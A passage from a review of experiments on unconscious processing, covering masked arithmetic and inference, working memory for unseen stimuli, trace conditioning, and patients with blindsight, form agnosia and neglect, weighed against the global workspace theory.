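In a 2012 experiment, François Ric and Dominique Muller used masking to hide both a pair of digits and the instruction that told people what to do with them. People responded faster to a visible 5 after a hidden 2 and 3, but only if a hidden instruction to add had come first. For the hidden instruction to have this effect, people would have to read it, change what they were doing, keep it in mind, apply it to the digits and work out the sum.

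In *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, Tal and Mudrik (2024) repeated the experiment using a plan that reviewers had approved in advance. The word "add" or "feel" appeared for 30 milliseconds and two digits appeared for 20 milliseconds, each between masks. After another 1.2 seconds a digit or a letter appeared, and people pressed a key to indicate which it was. Each person did three times as many trials as in the original.

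Tal and Mudrik also made the awareness test easier. In the original test, people had to name the hidden pair out of all the possible pairs, so someone who saw one digit clearly could still fail. In the new version, people chose between two pairs and, in a separate test, between the two instructions.

Only 126 of the 269 volunteers in the first experiment were usable, partly because many of the others could identify the hidden stimuli. Those who remained chose the right digits 50.0% of the time and the right instruction 50.3% of the time. The hidden instruction did not affect how fast they responded to the sum. The data were about seven times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

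Rating visibility after every trial might have disrupted a delicate effect, so the second experiment, again with 126 people, omitted the ratings and followed the original more closely. The instruction and digits were less well hidden this time. In the later test, on trials where people said they had seen nothing, they still picked the right instruction 58% of the time and the right digits 53% of the time. But the instruction did not affect responses to the sum.

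These results are strong evidence against the original finding, but Tal and Mudrik acknowledge that they cannot tell which of the required steps failed. Their main task had no version in which people could see the instruction and digits. Other researchers had already found that visible instructions can prime arithmetic, but a visible version of this task would show whether the effect survives a 1.2-second wait, which is much longer than most masked priming lasts.

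### Scenes, pairs and familiar combinations

Unconscious combination has also been tested with pictures, rather than words or sums. In 2011 Liad Mudrik and others reported that a picture hidden by flash suppression became visible sooner if it contained an object that did not belong in the scene. The object and the scene may each be ordinary, so detecting the mismatch requires relating one to the other. Tal and Mudrik note that larger studies by Moors and others in 2016 and by Biderman and Mudrik in 2018 did not reproduce such effects.

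Before those failures, Mudrik, Faivre and Koch (2014) had proposed a narrower thesis than Hassin's in *Information integration without awareness*. They argued that people can combine unseen items if the items are close together in space and time, if the relation between them is simple, or if people have already learned that relation consciously. On this view, people need consciousness to establish a new connection but can later use it unconsciously. A hidden 2 and 3 might activate 5 because most people know that sum by heart, but this would not show that they can work out "9 − 3 − 4" unconsciously.

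A more recent positive result fits this view. In *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* (2024), people judged whether two visible numbers fell on the same side of 5. Two hidden numbers appeared first, and the relation between them affected the judgement. When both pairs had the same relation, this hindered people, though a match usually helps. If the finding holds up, the brain can relate two unseen numbers to each other. But people were consciously making the same comparison on the visible numbers throughout, so they had already set up the process that was applied to the hidden ones.

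### Decisions with a hidden premise

Most of these experiments differ in both the task and how they hide the information, so a failure on a complex task may reflect stronger suppression instead of greater complexity. Remiszewski, Łacny and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?* by keeping the masking the same and changing only the decision.

The 40 participants, all native Polish speakers, gave advice about imaginary people and products. In a simple trial, they first read that they would learn either that Edward is clever or that Edward is stupid, and that they would have to decide whether a friend should hire him. The words "Edward is" then appeared one at a time, followed by the hidden last word, which lasted about 32 milliseconds on average. A string of random capital letters appeared for 100 milliseconds before the hidden word, and another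 appeared for 33 milliseconds after it. Participants answered by clicking on the "yes" or "no" side of a slider.

The other two kinds of trial required people to combine the hidden word with something they had read. For example, they might read that Mary wanted to hire a physicist, and the hidden word indicated whether John was a physicist or an accountant. In the hardest version, Mary wanted someone with a science degree, so people also had to infer that a physicist has one.

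| Decision | What people could read | Hidden word | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Edward is clever or stupid | "clever" or "stupid" | 57.9% | 54.2–61.7% |
| Context needed | Mary wants a physicist | "physicist" or "accountant" | 54.2% | 51.4–57.0% |
| Inference needed | Mary wants someone with a science degree | "physicist" or "accountant" | 52.3% | 49.0–55.6% |

Each person made 20 decisions of each kind, and the intervals are based on the variation between participants. Accuracy was reliably above chance (50%) for the simple decisions and those that needed context, but not for those that needed inference. On 15 other trials where the last word was visible, people were right 94% of the time.

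The researchers set the duration of the hidden word by repeatedly testing each person with other words and shortening the exposure until the person scored close to 50%. In the final test, people read, for example, that a sentence would end in either "lettuce" or the invented word "wradon". They then saw "Claire eats" and a masked ending, and decided whether the ending was a real word. They were right 51.1% of the time, and the upper end of the margin of error was only about 53%.

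That score is clearly lower than the 58% for simple decisions, which supports the claim that the hidden word influenced people without their seeing it. However, the simple decision is close to a direct test of perception, because people knew the word would be "clever" or "stupid" and only had to tell which. If that question had been the awareness test, the result would have indicated that people could discriminate the words. The actual awareness test used different words and a different question, and nobody rated visibility during the main task, so people may occasionally have glimpsed the words. In an interview afterwards, three people said they had read some hidden words. Only one of them wrote any down, and the two words that person wrote had not appeared in the experiment.

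### A boundary or a weak signal?

The pattern looks like a gradual approach to a limit. Remiszewski and colleagues regard it as broadly consistent with the workspace theory, but they do not claim to have found the limit. Accuracy differed significantly only between the simple decisions and those that needed inference. The data were about three and a half times as likely if accuracy was the same for the two harder kinds of decision as if it differed. The researchers also could not tell whether accuracy declined steadily or dropped once, after the simple decisions.

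A weak signal could explain some of the decline if inference is harder even with visible words. The 94% accuracy on visible trials combines all three kinds of decision. If, as an extreme case, people saw equally many of each kind and made all their mistakes on inference, they would have been right on 81% of inference trials, which is 31 points above chance instead of the maximum 50. The same proportional loss would reduce 57.9% to about 55%, just inside the margin of error for inference with hidden words. If the mistakes were spread evenly, there would be no such loss, and accuracy on inference should have stayed near 58%. Separate scores for each kind of decision with visible words would help settle this.

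People had also read different words before each kind of decision. In the simple trials, both possible endings had just appeared on the screen. When Mary wanted a physicist, the word "physicist" had appeared too, so people could answer correctly by recognising a repeated word. When she wanted someone with a science degree, they had seen neither "physicist" nor "accountant" in that trial. An earlier word can make a masked one easier to perceive, so the signal may not have been equally strong across the trials, even with identical masking.

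Kiesel and colleagues' account of action triggers predicts the same decline. Someone who has read that Mary wants a physicist can consciously prepare to answer "yes" to that word, but preparing for every occupation that requires a science degree is much harder. If people prepared in this way, they combined the information consciously before the hidden word appeared, so their success on the middle task is no evidence against the workspace theory.

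### What a fair test needs

A fair test would first ensure that people extract the same amount of information from the hidden stimulus in every condition. Researchers could measure this by asking participants to identify the same words or digits, after the same preparation, in both the single-step task and the chain. If a hidden 4 affects simple comparisons but people can extract nothing from it when they prepare to add first, the chain has failed before its second step.

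The tasks should also be equally difficult when people can see all the stimuli. Since chaining itself adds time and errors, researchers would need a single operation that is as slow and error-prone as the chain. If people could still perform that operation on hidden stimuli but not the chain, difficulty alone could not explain the failure.

Finally, the experiment needs a visible control with an equally weak signal, such as a faint digit that people report seeing but identify no more accurately than the hidden one. If people could not chain operations on either digit, the weak signal would be the likely reason. If they could do so only with the faint digit, the result would support the workspace theory much more strongly than a comparison with clearly visible digits can.

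## Memory and learning without awareness

When one operation depends on the result of another, that result has to last until it is used. Dehaene and Naccache predicted that information can stay active for that long only if it is conscious. Masked priming fades quickly, which fits this prediction, but people in priming experiments have no reason to remember the prime. Since 2011, researchers have tested the prediction more directly by asking people to remember stimuli they say they did not see.

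### Remembering unseen stripes

In *Working memory without consciousness*, Soto, Mäntylä and Silvanto (2011) showed people a faint patch of tilted stripes. Two to five seconds later, a clearly visible patch appeared, and people judged whether it was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise from the first. They also rated how well they had seen the first patch, from 1 (not at all) to 4. Even on trials they rated 1, they judged the tilt better than chance, including when visible distractors appeared during the delay. Working memory is the ability to hold information for a few seconds and use it, and most psychologists had assumed that everything in it was conscious.

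Persuh, LaRock and Berger (2018) object in *Working Memory and Consciousness* that such experiments depend on people's own ratings of what they saw, so people may be remembering stripes they saw faintly.

Franco-Martínez, Rey-Sáez and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating the unconscious working memory effect*, repeated David Soto's experiment in 19 laboratories with 531 people, who did 720 trials each. The team included Soto and David Shanks, who has criticised selecting "unaware" people after testing. On trials where people reported seeing nothing, they were right 55% of the time. People who were better at detecting whether stripes had appeared also did slightly better on these trials (r = 0.23), so faint perception may explain part of the effect.

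Franco-Martínez and colleagues therefore estimated how someone who could not detect the stripes at all would perform. They estimated 52.1%, still significantly above chance. The detection scores were highly reliable, so random error is unlikely to explain this result. The effect probably exists, but in this estimate more than half of the five-point advantage disappears when a person cannot detect the stripes.

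*Unmasking Unconscious Working Memory using a Bias-Free Face Ensemble Paradigm* describes another way to deal with cautious reports. People briefly saw groups of emotional faces, and the researchers tested detection by having them choose between two intervals, so the result did not depend on how willing they were to report seeing something. People could not detect the relevant features of the groups but could still tell the groups apart after a delay. *Unconscious Visual Working Memory*, a meta-analysis by Gambarota, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2022), also found support for unconscious working memory, though the size of the effect depended on how researchers hid the stimulus and tested memory.

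### An unseen square in one of twenty places

People seem to retain much more about where an unseen stimulus was. *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* (Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which a faint grey square appeared for 17 milliseconds in one of 20 places around a circle, followed by masks at all 20. After 2.5 to 4 seconds, a different letter appeared in each place. Participants named the letter where the square had been, guessing if necessary, and then rated how well they had seen the square.

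When the 17 participants reported no experience of the square, they chose its exact location 22.4% of the time, compared with 5% expected from guessing. When they reported seeing it, they were correct 69.1% of the time. After the longest delay, they still located 21.1% of the unseen squares, and a visible distractor during the delay made no detectable difference.

In a second experiment, 21 people also had to memorise either one digit or five before the square appeared. With five digits, their answers on unseen trials were less precise but fell within two places of the square just as often as with one. Their answers also fell within this range as often after four seconds as with no delay. Trübutschek, Marti and Dehaene (2019), in *Temporal-order information can be maintained in non-conscious working memory*, later found that people could retain two unseen locations and their order for 2.5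 seconds.

In their 2017 experiments, Trübutschek and colleagues found no correlation between how well people detected the square and how well they located it on unseen trials. They concluded that this memory does not depend on overall visibility. But their first experiment had 17 participants, and in a sample that size a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a link as weak as the one in the 19-laboratory study.

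### Did people remember the square or a guess?

People might also guess where the square was as soon as it appears, think "top left", and consciously remember that thought until the letters appear. Unconscious information would then influence the guess, but the memory would be an ordinary conscious one.

Behaviour alone cannot rule this out, so Trübutschek and colleagues used magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. When people had seen the square, two brain rhythms, alpha and beta (8 to 30 cycles per second), weakened and stayed weak throughout the delay. This did not happen on unseen trials. The researchers also looked for brain activity that matched the place a person would eventually choose. It appeared early on seen trials, but on unseen trials they found none until about the time the letters appeared.

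If people held a conscious guess on only a few trials, averaging over all the unseen trials could hide it. Dehaene, in *Relation entre conscience et mémoire de travail*, a 2026 lecture, allows that this may happen on a minority of trials. The researchers therefore also examined the correct unseen trials separately, counting answers within two places of the square as correct. People met this standard about half the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If they either retained the location or guessed at random, they must have retained it on about a third of trials, because

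1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2.

About two-thirds of the correct trials would then involve real retention. If conscious guesses were responsible, the rhythms should have weakened visibly on those trials, and they did not.

One other analysis suggests that people may have seen the square on some trials they rated as unseen. Trübutschek and colleagues trained a program to distinguish seen from unseen trials by their brain activity, and found that it could also weakly separate correct from incorrect unseen trials. It did so between about 370 and 720 milliseconds after the square, when activity on seen trials also differs from activity on unseen ones. They consider this result too noisy to interpret. They had usable recordings from only 13 people, with roughly 80 unseen trials each, and acknowledge that they may have missed weak activity during the delay.

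### Storage without firing

On unseen trials, brain activity reflected the square's location for about half a second. After that the researchers could find no trace of it, yet people could still use the information seconds later. Trübutschek and colleagues suggest that the brain stored it in temporary changes to the connections between neurons, known as activity-silent storage. They adapted a model that Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks published in 2008, which works like this:

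1. The square makes a group of neurons that represent its location fire briefly.
2. Calcium builds up in their nerve endings, which makes each ending more likely to release its chemical transmitter the next time it receives a signal.
3. The neurons stop firing, but the connections within the group remain stronger for several seconds.
4. A general signal, such as the appearance of the letters, excites neurons for every location. The group with strengthened connections responds most, and the location becomes available again.

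In the model, the strength of a connection is proportional to *u* × *x*, where *u* is the probability of release and *x* is the fraction of transmitter available. Firing raises *u* and lowers *x*, but *x* recovers before *u* falls back, which leaves the connection stronger than before.

When Trübutschek and colleagues simulated 4,000 trials with a mask of intermediate strength, the group of neurons spontaneously fired again during the delay on about half of them. This refreshed the connections and made recall nearly accurate. On the other trials the group stayed silent until the recall signal, and recall was worse but still above chance. The two outcomes resemble seen and unseen trials, although the simulation cannot show that the brain uses this mechanism.

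In the model, the strengthening of connections decays with a time constant of four seconds, so only about 37% of it remains after the longest delay. People's memory for unseen squares did not detectably decline over that time. A weakened connection might still be strong enough to produce the right answer, but the model implies that the memory should eventually fail. Longer delays could test this.

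The best evidence for silent storage comes from memories of visible stimuli. Dehaene describes a 2024 experiment in which Matthew Panichello and colleagues recorded from hundreds of prefrontal neurons while monkeys remembered a location over a delay. On single trials, the neurons switched together between periods when their firing revealed the location and periods when it did not, although they seemed to fire throughout the delay when their activity was averaged over trials. The strength of connections between some pairs of neurons also depended on which location the monkey was remembering. Dehaene infers that even a consciously perceived item can become unconscious for part of the delay and return to consciousness later.

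Some experiments have found brain activity while people remember unseen stimuli, which suggests that silent storage is not the whole explanation. In *Maintenance of non-consciously presented information engages the prefrontal cortex*, Bergström and Eriksson (2014) used the attentional blink to make people miss letters, and found sustained prefrontal activity while people retained the missed letters. Letters missed in this way are preconscious, so they may leave a stronger trace than a masked square.

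Gambarota, Luria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Unconscious*, measured a voltage difference between the two sides of the head that normally appears while people remember something on one side of a display. On trials where participants said they had not seen the tilt of the stripes, this difference was larger when they remembered the tilt correctly than when they answered incorrectly. However, only 14 of the 24 participants had enough usable trials for this comparison, and as a group they did not remember the unseen tilt significantly better than chance. A similar voltage difference appeared on trials with no stripes, so the signal may have reflected an attempt to remember something. The delay lasted only 0.9 seconds after the mask, and Trübutschek and colleagues would expect some activity early in a delay.

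### Rotating a location nobody saw

If a silent memory consists only of altered connections, people should be able to retrieve it but not transform it while it stays silent. Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues (2019), in *Probing the limits of activity-silent non-conscious working memory*, tested this with a version of the square task that used 24 places. Halfway through a three-second delay, people saw a symbol that meant they should either report the original place or move it a third of the way round the circle, clockwise or anticlockwise. *Put your activity-silent non-conscious working memory to work* (2019), a summary from CEA, the French research organisation that ran the experiment, describes this design.

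People could give the rotated location better than chance even when they had not seen the square, but their brain activity gave reason to doubt that the rotation was unconscious. After the instruction to rotate, the alpha and beta rhythms weakened on unseen trials, as they did on seen trials. At around the same time, the researchers could decode from brain activity the starting location that, when rotated, would give the person's answer, and then the answer itself.

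They conclude that people retrieved a guess about the location and rotated it consciously. Participants could still truthfully report that they had not seen the square, because they were conscious only of the guess. The researchers therefore propose calling the silent store "short-term memory" and reserving "working memory" for information that people can manipulate. The same explanation could apply to experiments on unconscious reasoning if people have enough time to form a hunch.

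The weakening of the rhythms may be a sign of mental effort instead of consciousness, since rotating even a random guess takes effort. If so, it cannot show that the rotation was conscious. It would still be useful evidence about early guesses in the 2017 experiment, because remembering a guess for four seconds should take about as much effort as remembering a seen location. Memory for unseen stimuli seems inflexible in another way, since Pedale and colleagues detected it only for targets on the side where people expected them.

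### Learning across a gap

Some forms of learning also require the brain to keep information over time. In eyeblink conditioning, a person repeatedly hears a tone and feels a puff of air on the eye, until the tone alone makes them blink. As *Effects of working memory load and CS-US intervals on delay eyeblink conditioning* explains, in delay conditioning the puff begins before the tone ends. In trace conditioning, there is a gap between the end of the tone and the puff.

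The experiment in *Autism and Classical Eyeblink Conditioning* used typical timings. In the trace version, the tone lasted 200 milliseconds, and the puff came after another 500 milliseconds of silence. In the delay version, the tone continued until the puff ended. The puff began 700 milliseconds after the start of the tone in both cases, so the versions differed only in whether silence separated the tone from the puff.

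In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire compared delay and trace conditioning, using gaps of 500 to 1,000 milliseconds between the sound and the puff for trace conditioning. They then asked participants what they had noticed about the timing of the sounds and puffs. Healthy volunteers acquired delay conditioning whether or not they had realised that the sound predicted the puff, but only those who had realised this acquired trace conditioning. Patients with amnesia from hippocampal damage acquired delay conditioning normally but failed to acquire trace conditioning.

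*In the Blink of an Eye* summarises Clark and Squire's explanation, in which the cerebellum can link a sound to an overlapping puff of air without help from the cortex, but working memory has to contribute when there is a gap between the sound and the puff.

### Knowing the rule and hearing the tone

All of Clark and Squire's volunteers could hear the sounds and feel the puffs. Those who failed at trace conditioning did not know that the sounds predicted the puffs, which psychologists call lacking contingency awareness. Contingency awareness differs from awareness of the stimulus, which masking removes, so the finding cannot show whether the brain can retain an unperceived tone across a gap. It does suggest that consciously perceiving the tone was not enough for learning.

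The finding also doesn't show whether awareness caused the learning. When asked, people can deliberately produce blinks that look like conditioned ones, so participants who expected the puff may have blinked on purpose. Or they may have learned to blink first and worked out the rule when they noticed themselves blinking.

Peter Lovibond and David Shanks challenged the other half of Clark and Squire's result, that delay conditioning needs no awareness. They argued that questions asked after an experiment can miss what people knew during it. In 2016 Gabrielle Weidemann and colleagues found that many people failed to learn when they did not notice which visual stimulus predicted a puff of air, even though the experiment ensured that they attended to the stimulus. Telling people which stimulus predicted the puff greatly increased learned blinking. This is better evidence that awareness matters,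 but it also suggests that the gap between stimulus and puff in trace conditioning may not explain why.

*Fishnition* cites studies of masked stimuli and of patients in a vegetative state as evidence that trace conditioning does not require awareness. In 2009 Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues found trace conditioning in patients who showed no outward sign of awareness, but not in healthy people under anaesthesia. Patients who learned more were more likely to recover. The researchers took the learning as a possible sign of hidden consciousness, whereas *Fishnition* treats it as a reason to doubt that trace conditioning requires consciousness. Checking either interpretation would require another way to tell whether the patients were conscious.

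Most researchers still accept that healthy people need contingency awareness to learn an association between stimuli separated by a gap in time. Trace conditioning, which produces this kind of learning, is much less convincing as a test for consciousness in animals or in a language model. Some researchers have used it to test honeybees and fruit flies, and others have adapted it for a language model.

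### Rewards for unseen symbols

In 2008 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues tested whether people could learn to link symbols they could not see with rewards. On each trial a masked abstract symbol appeared, and people chose whether to gamble or play safe. Gambling won money after one symbol and lost it after another. They then saw the result of the gamble. Over many trials, people learned to gamble more often after the winning symbol.

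If participants really did not see the symbols, learning from them is more impressive than remembering an unseen square for four seconds. The brain has to keep some trace of the symbol until the outcome arrives, link it to both the choice and the reward, and build up that link over many trials.

Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2020), in *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*, tried to repeat the result. When they followed the original method, people again seemed to learn, but a separate test could not establish that everyone had been unaware of the symbols. In a second experiment, the researchers adjusted the display to each person's threshold, asked about visibility on every trial, and removed the trials on which people had seen something. The remaining data favoured the conclusion that people had not learned.

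The obvious explanation is that glimpses of the symbols produced the original effect, but the stricter procedure might also have weakened the signal or disrupted the learning. In a later experiment, Skora and others let people learn about the symbols in plain view. When the symbols were hidden again, people could not use what they had learned to choose correctly. So the problem cannot only be that people fail to form the association, although weak signals could explain this result too.

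### Which memories need consciousness?

Researchers who study amnesia agree that some memory does not require conscious remembering. In *Larger capacity for unconscious versus conscious episodic memory*, Schneider and colleagues (2021) describe the traditional view that people need consciousness to form memories of events but not for skill learning, priming or conditioning. This view came from studies of patients with hippocampal damage, who could no longer form memories of events but could still learn in these other ways. The patients usually perceived the stimuli consciously when they learned, so their learning does not show whether a memory can begin with a stimulus the person did not consciously perceive.

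The experiments with stripes and squares are evidence that people can remember something they did not consciously see, at least for a few seconds. The results count against a strict claim of "no memory without consciousness", unless one both dismisses people's reports of seeing nothing and doubts the estimate of 52.1% for people who cannot detect the stripes. They narrow the prediction of workspace theory but do not refute it, because Dehaene and Naccache had always accepted that unseen stimuli could leave traces in neural connections. Workspace theorists can still argue that people need consciousness to keep a memory active and work with it. In a related case, some patients with brain damage reach accurately for an object only if they do not have to wait.

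Experiments by Schneider and colleagues challenge the traditional view of memory for events. They showed people masked cartoons in which animals entered and left a hiding place, then tested up to six minutes later whether people knew which animals had been inside together. To answer, people would have had to combine several unseen events and remember the result. Only those who usually make decisions by intuition did better than chance after a delay. Such memory would be a much more serious problem for the workspace theory than memory for a single location, but the effect was confined to one group of participants, so it needs a replication as large as the one for the stripes.

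## Patients who act on what they say they cannot see

In healthy people, an unseen stimulus usually shifts a response by a few milliseconds or makes one answer slightly more likely. Some patients with brain damage do far more with stimuli they say they cannot see. They can point to a light, tell which way a spot moved or walk round an obstacle. These patients live with the damage for years, so researchers can also study whether people ever learn to use such information for their own purposes.

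### Blindsight, from the first cases to GY

Each half of the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, handles the opposite half of the visual field, so people who lose one half of this cortex become blind on the other side. *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* recounts that Ernst Pöppel, Richard Held and Douglas Frost reported the first cases of blindsight in 1973, in patients who correctly pointed to stimuli they said they could not see. Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues then found further abilities in a patient known as DB and named the condition.

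Researchers have studied a man known as GY more than any other patient. Phillips gives his history in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021). When GY was eight, a traffic accident destroyed his left primary visual cortex, except for a small part that serves the centre of vision. He says he has lost all vision to his right, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts.

When researchers flash lights on GY's right and ask him to press a button if he sees something, he almost never presses it. In forced-choice tasks, he has to answer on every trial, for instance by saying which way a pattern moved or in which of two intervals a spot appeared. His accuracy depends heavily on the stimulus. He has located a striped patch correctly on 64% of trials, and in some conditions he judges the direction of movement almost perfectly.

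GY sometimes reports awareness of a stimulus in his blind field and sometimes doesn't, even when the stimulus and its location are the same. In a 1997 experiment by Robert Kentridge and colleagues, he knew where a black circle would flash and had to choose the interval in which it appeared. At two places in his blind field, he was right 98% and 97% of the time and reported awareness on 65% and 62% of trials.

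### TN walks down a corridor

Unlike GY, who could in principle rely on his good side in daily life, TN was left clinically blind when two successive strokes destroyed his visual cortex on both sides. Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described him in 2008 in *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex*. Brain scans showed no working primary visual cortex.

The researchers asked TN to walk down a long corridor without his white cane. According to Scientific American's *Blindsight*, they had to persuade him, and Weiskrantz walked close behind him. A video shows TN turning skilfully to avoid barriers along the way.

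TN didn't come to trust this ability. A journalist from The Independent visited him two years later and found that he now got through obstacle courses more efficiently but still asked for someone's arm when he left the testing session. He couldn't identify the obstacles. When the journalist stood in for a wooden stick as the obstacle, TN asked whether someone was there. He had recovered a little sight by then, so his question may mean he was somewhat aware of the obstacle, though he might also have heard the journalist.

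### Little use without a prompt

TN was cautious, and researchers had to talk him into the walk, which fits Dehaene and Naccache's claim that blindsight patients do not start actions on the basis of what they cannot see. But nobody told him when to turn once he was walking, and Phillips cites the case as an apparent example of spontaneous, voluntary behaviour. Phillips also cites experiments by Petra Stoerig in which patients detected stimuli in the blind field as well without a warning cue as with one.

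Still, patients seldom use information from the blind field in everyday life. Workspace theorists take this as a sign that the information is unconscious. Phillips objects that people consciously experience many things they never act on, such as the hum of a computer fan. A patient who doubts that anything is there also has little reason to act on it.

Some evidence supports Block's suspicion that the information is too poor to act on. DB could tell an X from an O, which seemed to show that he perceived shapes. But he could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, and Weiskrantz later concluded that he had no real sense of form. Iona Alexander and Alan Cowey found something similar with colour in 2010. GY told red from blue 92% of the time when his eyes were open as the coloured patch appeared. When he kept his eyes closed until the patch had appeared, he was right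 48% of the time, no better than guessing. He seems to have noticed how strongly the sudden change stood out, without perceiving either colour. Someone who knows only that something changed on the right has little information for deciding what to do, whether or not that knowledge is conscious.

### GY fails to say where the stripes were not

An exclusion task avoids part of this problem because it requires the same information as an ordinary forced choice. Navindra Persaud and Alan Cowey gave GY such a task in *Blindsight is unlike normal conscious vision* (2008). A striped patch appeared in the upper or lower part of one side of his visual field, and he had to name the part where it had not appeared.

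On his good side, GY could name the location where the stripes had not appeared, and he improved as their contrast increased, but on his blind side higher contrast led to more errors. With high-contrast stripes on that side, he named their actual location on 62% of trials when told to name the other one, and on 64% when told to name the actual one. The stripes made him more likely to name their actual location, and changing the instruction had almost no effect.

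Persaud and Cowey argue that conscious information would have helped GY answer correctly. Phillips replies that GY might simply have chosen the place with the stronger signal, as in the ordinary task, and switched to the other place only when he saw the stripes. If GY was very reluctant to count anything as seeing, he would hardly ever have switched.

That rule is a strange one to follow in a binary exclusion task, however, because even a weak hunch is a reason to give the opposite answer. Phillips makes a better point when he asks why unconscious information that can guide a slow, deliberate choice could not also guide the opposite choice. Workspace theorists can reply that the information biased GY's answer directly, much as a masked prime prepares a hand movement, without giving him a hunch he could reverse. If so, GY failed at exclusion because he could not use the location as a premise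 in his reasoning, which is what Block means by lack of access.

### What a short delay removes

Patients can also steer a hand around things in the blind field, but only if they move at once. In 2009 Christopher Striemer and colleagues had a patient with damage to the primary visual cortex reach past obstacles. The patient adjusted the reach to avoid obstacles in the blind field without reporting them, but did not adjust it after a two-second delay. Robert Whitwell and colleagues found the same with grasping in 2011. Their patient opened her fingers wider for larger objects in the blind field when she reached immediately, but not when she had to wait.

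In experiments by Trübutschek and colleagues, healthy people could still locate an unseen square four seconds later, so these results may not be the direct support they appear to be for the workspace theory's prediction that unconscious information fades quickly. The delay may matter instead because the brain calculates the path of a reach or the width of a grip only when a movement is about to begin, and doesn't store the result, whether or not the person saw the object. This explanation has some support from a patient with a different kind of damage, who could see objects but not their shapes.

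### DF and the two visual systems

Carbon monoxide poisoning left a woman known as DF with visual form agnosia, an inability to recognise shapes by sight, though she could still see colours and textures. In 1991 Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues put a disc with a slot in front of her and turned it to various angles. She was often far off when they asked her to hold a card at the same angle as the slot, but when they asked her to post the card through it, she turned her hand to the right angle as she reached and usually succeeded.

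Milner and Goodale explained this with two pathways that leave the primary visual cortex. The ventral stream runs to the temporal lobe and lets people recognise and describe objects. The dorsal stream runs to the parietal lobe and guides movements. DF had lost much of the ventral stream, so on this account she relied on the dorsal stream to guide her hand. In *Unconscious knowledge*, Augusto (2011) says the dorsal stream evolved first and supplies the unconscious information that guides patients whose ventral stream is damaged.

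DF's grip, too, stopped matching an object's size after a two-second delay. This fits Milner and Goodale's view that the dorsal stream works from moment to moment, and that action after a delay depends on what the ventral stream has stored. DF could consciously see that an object was there and was unaware only of its shape.

Damage to the parietal lobe can cause roughly the opposite problem, optic ataxia. Patients recognise what they see but misdirect their reaches, especially towards things away from the centre of vision. *Optic ataxia as a model to investigate the role of the posterior parietal cortex in visually guided action* describes a test of how people take account of objects they are not reaching for, in which they reach between two upright cylinders to touch a strip behind them. The cylinders stand at least 16 centimetres apart, so there is little risk of hitting one, but healthy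 people and patients with visual form agnosia still shift their path slightly when a cylinder moves. In a patient known as MH, optic ataxia disrupted both this adjustment and reaching for targets.

Conscious vision can also return without the automatic eye movements that normally go with it. When healthy people look towards a moving pattern, their eyes involuntarily start to follow its motion. *Perceptual restoration fails to recover unconscious processing for smooth eye movements* reports that this response did not return in stroke patients who had regained some perception of motion in the blind field. Poor aim does not explain the loss, because their eyes landed on the patterns there about as accurately as on the good side, missing the centre by an average of 1.31 degrees in one field and 1.38 in the other.

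### Criticism of DF's case and of the illusion experiments

Later work has made the division between the two streams look less sharp. In 2012 Marc Himmelbach and colleagues compared DF with more healthy people than the original studies had included, and found signs that her movements were impaired too. That year Thomas Schenk used a mirror to separate the object DF saw from the one she touched. When her fingers closed on nothing, her grip no longer matched the size of the object she saw, which suggested that she had been relying on touch to correct her movements. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale replied that reaching for something that isn't there is a kind of mime, and so may depend on the ventral stream. In their experiments, DF's grip matched the size of the object she saw as long as she touched an object at the end of the reach, even if that object was always the same size. Touch alone is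 a poor explanation for this result, because touching an object that never changed size couldn't tell her the size of the one she saw.

Dehaene and Naccache also cited evidence that size illusions hardly affect a quick grasp by healthy people, but this evidence has held up less well. In a 1995 experiment, Salvatore Aglioti and colleagues had people judge and grasp discs that looked larger or smaller depending on the circles around them. Volker Franz and colleagues pointed out that people had compared two discs when judging but had reached for only one. When Franz's team made the tasks more alike, the illusion affected both to a similar extent. In 2016 Karl Kopiske and colleagues tested 144 people in four laboratories and confirmed that the illusion affects grasping. They also ruled out that people were merely steering their fingers around the surrounding circles.

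DF's case remains good evidence that vision can guide hand movements better than it guides judgement. But the claim that illusions affect what people see without affecting their hand movements no longer gives much support to the idea that everyone has a separate, unconscious system for action.

### The burning house

Spatial neglect, which usually follows damage to the right side of the brain, makes patients ignore things on their left even if their primary visual cortex is intact. In 1988 John Marshall and Peter Halligan showed a patient with neglect drawings of two houses, one above the other, that were the same except for flames coming out of the left side of one. The patient said that the houses were identical and thought it silly to be asked which she would rather live in, but she usually chose the one that wasn't burning.

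The flames were easy to see and the patient's problem was mainly with attention, so in Dehaene's terms the flames were probably preconscious. They seem to have affected a preference, which is less like a reflex than reaching is. However, when Edoardo Bisiach and Maria Luisa Rusconi gave similar drawings to other patients in 1990, some consistently preferred the burning house. These patients must have registered some difference between the drawings, but there is no sign that they understood it as a fire.

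Unnoticed objects also influence how patients with neglect move, but this doesn't reliably keep them safe. These patients adjust their reach between the two cylinders much as healthy people do. But when 12 patients walked through a virtual scene with moving obstacles in *Perceptual and locomotor factors affect obstacle avoidance in persons with visuospatial neglect* (Aravind and Lamontagne, 2014), eight collided with obstacles that came from the neglected side or from straight ahead.

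### Is blindsight just poor sight?

Phillips argues that people with blindsight, too, have weak experience and a strict criterion for reporting it. He adds that their vision is so unlike ordinary sight that they do not call it seeing.

GY has a strict criterion in some tasks. In 1998 Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey measured his criterion at about 1.87 when he had to say whether a stimulus was present, and close to zero in forced choices. Like the cautious viewer in the signal-detection example, he could therefore deny seeing most stimuli and still do well in forced choices without a second, unconscious source of information.

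What patients say also depends on how researchers ask. In 2001 Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth flashed a bright spot at various places on GY's blind side. He hardly ever responded when they told him to press a button if he saw something, but when they told him to press it if he was aware of something, he responded across large parts of the same area.

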